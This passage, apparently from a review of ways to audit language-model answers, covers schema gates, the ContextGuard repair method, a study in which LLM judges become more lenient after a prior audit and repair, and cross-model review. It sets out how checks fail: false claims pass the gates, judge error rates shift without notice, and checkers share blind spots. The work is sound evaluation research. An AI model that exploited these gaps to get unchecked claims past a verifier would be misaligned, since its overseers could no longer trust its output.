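The two measures can diverge because the models made fewer claims the second time. Sonnet's figures imply a drop from 13.7 claims per explanation to 12.3, a net loss of about one rejected claim and half a verified one. Gupta suggests that capable models drop claims they cannot substantiate. The system's selection rule may also contribute, because it keeps whichever list has fewer failing claims, so it would keep a list of two claims with one failure over a list of ten with two.

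The system shows users only the claims that pass. After repair, about a quarter of GPT-4o mini's explanations had no verified claims left, so the pass rate alone is a poor measure of what users see.

### Why passing a schema does not verify the prose

The gates check only the lists that the model declares, not the sentence itself. One sentence mentioned "general purchases", which was not an allowed name, but the claim passed because the model had left its lists empty. All three reviewers thought it should fail. They also unanimously accepted four claims that the gates had rejected, mainly because of number formats. Across the sample of 25 claims, chosen to test the first three gates, the reviewers' majority verdict matched the gates' result only half the time.

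A claim can also be false even if everything in it is declared correctly. "The reading room opens at 17:00 and closes at 9:00" uses only names and numbers from the notice. VERITYGATE always allows the numbers 0 to 3, so "Visitors may borrow up to three items" would also pass the number gate. "Visitors certainly want evening opening" contains no number and no unfamiliar name, so it would pass the first three gates if it cited the survey.

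The gates are still useful where the data are structured. They check a typical explanation in about 10 microseconds and return the same result every time. An auditor can use them to catch invented figures, then send the sentences that pass to a support checker.

### ContextGuard: repair with a list of things to leave alone

A model that repairs an answer can introduce new faults. If it corrected the library answer's borrowing limit, hedged the survey result and added two sentences about what the notice omits, it could exceed the five-sentence limit again. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextGuard*, tried to prevent this by telling the model what to preserve as well as what to fix. The method has five steps:

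1. **Reminder.** The prompt repeats the standing instructions and the final request, and the model writes a draft.
2. **Self-audit.** The same model lists the instructions it followed, the facts it used correctly, the things it may have missed and the things it may have got wrong.
3. **Specialist checks.** Further checks depend on the type of task. They cover format, the order of steps in a procedure, exceptions to rules, or numbers and comparisons.
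4. **Protected revision.** The model receives the suspected faults as a list to fix and the confirmed items as a list it must not change. It revises once.
5. **Rollback.** If the revision is much shorter, loses protected content or breaks the required structure, the system discards it and returns the draft.

For the library answer, the list of items to fix would include the borrowing limit, the clock format and the repeated sentence, and the protected list would include the 9:00 opening time.

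The test was CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which a model must apply rules and facts from a long text. Each task has about 17 yes-or-no criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them to pass. Nearly half of the failed answers from Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, missed three criteria or fewer, so a few corrections to each could have greatly increased the number of passing answers.

| Version, all with Qwen3.5-4B | Tasks solved |
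|---|---|
| Original answer | 9.6% |
| Self-Refine: the model criticizes its answer and rewrites it freely | 10.5% |
| ContextGuard | 13.8% |
| ContextGuard without specialist checks | 12.8% |
| ContextGuard without the reminder | 12.2% |
| ContextGuard without the protected list | 11.1% |
| ContextGuard without the self-audit | 10.5% |

With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, ContextGuard raised the share of tasks solved from 10.4% to 15.8%. The smaller model's gain did not extend to instructional procedures, where the share solved fell from 14.0% to 5.3%, although that is a drop from only eight tasks to three.

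ContextGuard failed 60 of the 183 tasks that the original answers solved, and solved 140 that they had not. Without the protected list, it failed 88 of the 183 and solved 108 new ones. Revision may not have caused all of these failures, because ContextGuard starts from a new draft written with the reminder, and the judge model that scored the answers was not perfectly consistent.

Jin and colleagues argue that free rewriting does worse because it damages correct content. Their counts only partly support this. Self-Refine solved 199 tasks, 74 of them new, so it lost 58 of the original 183, about the same as ContextGuard. ContextGuard did better because it repaired almost twice as many failed answers. The protected list seems to matter mainly because ContextGuard's more thorough revision would otherwise do more damage.

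Given the 60 lost tasks, an auditor should follow any repair by rerunning all the checks on the whole answer, including the parts that passed before.

### A judge that has just seen a repair

Running the checks again in the same conversation could change the verdicts. Mazaheri and Mazaheri reported in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (August 2026) that judge models flag fewer errors when the conversation already contains a completed audit and repair of something else.

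They gave three open-weight models step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. People had confirmed that every step was correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. Before each solution, the model saw an earlier audit and repair of a different problem, which it had itself produced. The researchers varied where this earlier work appeared and whose work the label said it was, giving four conditions:

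| Condition | Where the earlier work appears | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Own turn, own label | Among the judge's replies | The judge's work |
| Own turn, other label | Among the judge's replies | Another model's work |
| User's turn, own label | In the user's message | The judge's work |
| User's turn, other label | In the user's message | Another model's work |

Comparing conditions that differ only in label or only in position isolates the effect of each. For the two Qwen models, false-alarm rates differed by at most 0.8 percentage points across the four conditions. Position mattered only for Ministral-3-14B, which raised more false alarms when the earlier work was among its own replies.

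All four conditions contain an earlier exchange, so comparing them cannot show whether its content matters. The researchers therefore measured a baseline with no earlier exchange and added five controls:

| What comes before the new solution | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| An unrelated exchange of the same length | The effect of an audit, apart from the effect of extra text |
| An audit with no repair | The audit by itself |
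| An audit that the model then restates | The repair, apart from the effect of a further turn |
| An audit that finds a real error, and its repair | The effect of an earlier verdict of "incorrect" |
| An audit that finds a real error, restated | The repair of a real error |

Compared with the unrelated exchange, the audit and repair cut the false alarm rate by 4.0 and 3.6 percentage points on the two Qwen models and by 8.8 on Ministral. The rate fell with all five wordings of the instructions on all three models. On Ministral, the judge became even more lenient after an audit that had found a real error, so copying an earlier verdict of "correct" does not fully explain the reduction. Results from the other controls varied by model, so the cause remains unclear.

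To test whether the judges raised fewer false alarms because they had become more accurate, the researchers repeated the experiment with solutions that did contain an error. The share of these that the judges caught fell by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The judges had clearly become less likely to flag a solution. The researchers detected no improvement in how well the judges told good solutions from bad ones, though the test could have missed a small improvement.

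The leniency helped here because the judges had been too strict. One researcher read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and found 41 of them simply wrong. The same shift would make a judge worse if it already misses many faults.

For an auditor, the larger problem is that the checker's error rates change without notice. With no earlier replies in context, the larger Qwen model caught 90.1% of faulty solutions and wrongly flagged 23.2% of sound ones. When its earlier replies included an audit and a repair, these rates were 88.5% and about 19.7%. If 20% of a batch were faulty, the model in this second condition would flag about 33.5% of the batch. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the first condition would give an estimate of 15% faulty, a quarter too low.

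With little effort, the auditor can start a new conversation for each answer, use the same prompt every time, and measure the error rates under those conditions. This remedy is worth using even if the effect isn't universal, and it probably isn't. The researchers had excluded two Gemma models whose false-alarm rates hardly responded to changes in the instructions, and on one of these the earlier repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points. The experiment didn't test whether judges become more lenient about support from documents.

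### Self-audit, a separate checker or a person

A model that reviews its answer in a fresh conversation no longer sees the earlier turns, but it still has the same blind spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors.

Reviewing in a fresh session made little difference by itself. The F1 was 0.286, compared with 0.271 when the model reviewed its work in the original conversation. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), made a stronger case for fresh sessions, but the new analysis excludes one run of uncertain origin and finds no significant difference. Repeated review in the original conversation scored 0.217, significantly below a single review in a fresh session.

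A different model did not do significantly better on its own either. GPT-5.4 reached 0.323, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.240, below the original model's review of its own work. The benefit came from combining reviewers:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found, of 150 |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in the original conversation | 53 |
| Claude twice, in fresh sessions | 64 |
| Claude in the original conversation, and GPT-5.4 | 77 |
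| Claude in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 | 85 |

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a stronger reviewer rather than because it was a different model. On the 29 items where Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The table also uses one of the best combinations of runs. Across all combinations, the mixed pair of fresh reviews found between 45% and 57% of the errors, and two fresh Claude reviews found between 30% and 43%.

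The two models also shared many misses. In the run shown in the table, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65. The exact numbers are uncertain because an automatic matching program decided which errors each review had found, and it may have undercounted those found by reviews written in English. Even so, an auditor should not assume that multiplying two checkers' miss rates gives the rate at which both will fail.

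A separate model also needs to see the evidence. Gupta asked GPT-4o to choose the more useful of two explanations without showing it the data behind them. It preferred the versions written without detailed evidence and chose whichever explanation came first in 83% of comparisons.

Self-audit is easiest to set up and can be worthwhile for repair, as ContextGuard shows. A separate model in a fresh conversation is a better choice for the final verdict. It costs little more, perhaps a cent per answer with a cheap judge, and may catch problems the first model missed. Human review costs far more, so a person can usually check only a sample.

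The sample for review should include claims chosen at random from those that passed. Reviewing only flagged claims, or only claims on which two checkers disagree, would not reveal faults that both checkers missed. If a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen passed claims and finds no fault, the share of faulty claims among those that passed is probably below 3%.
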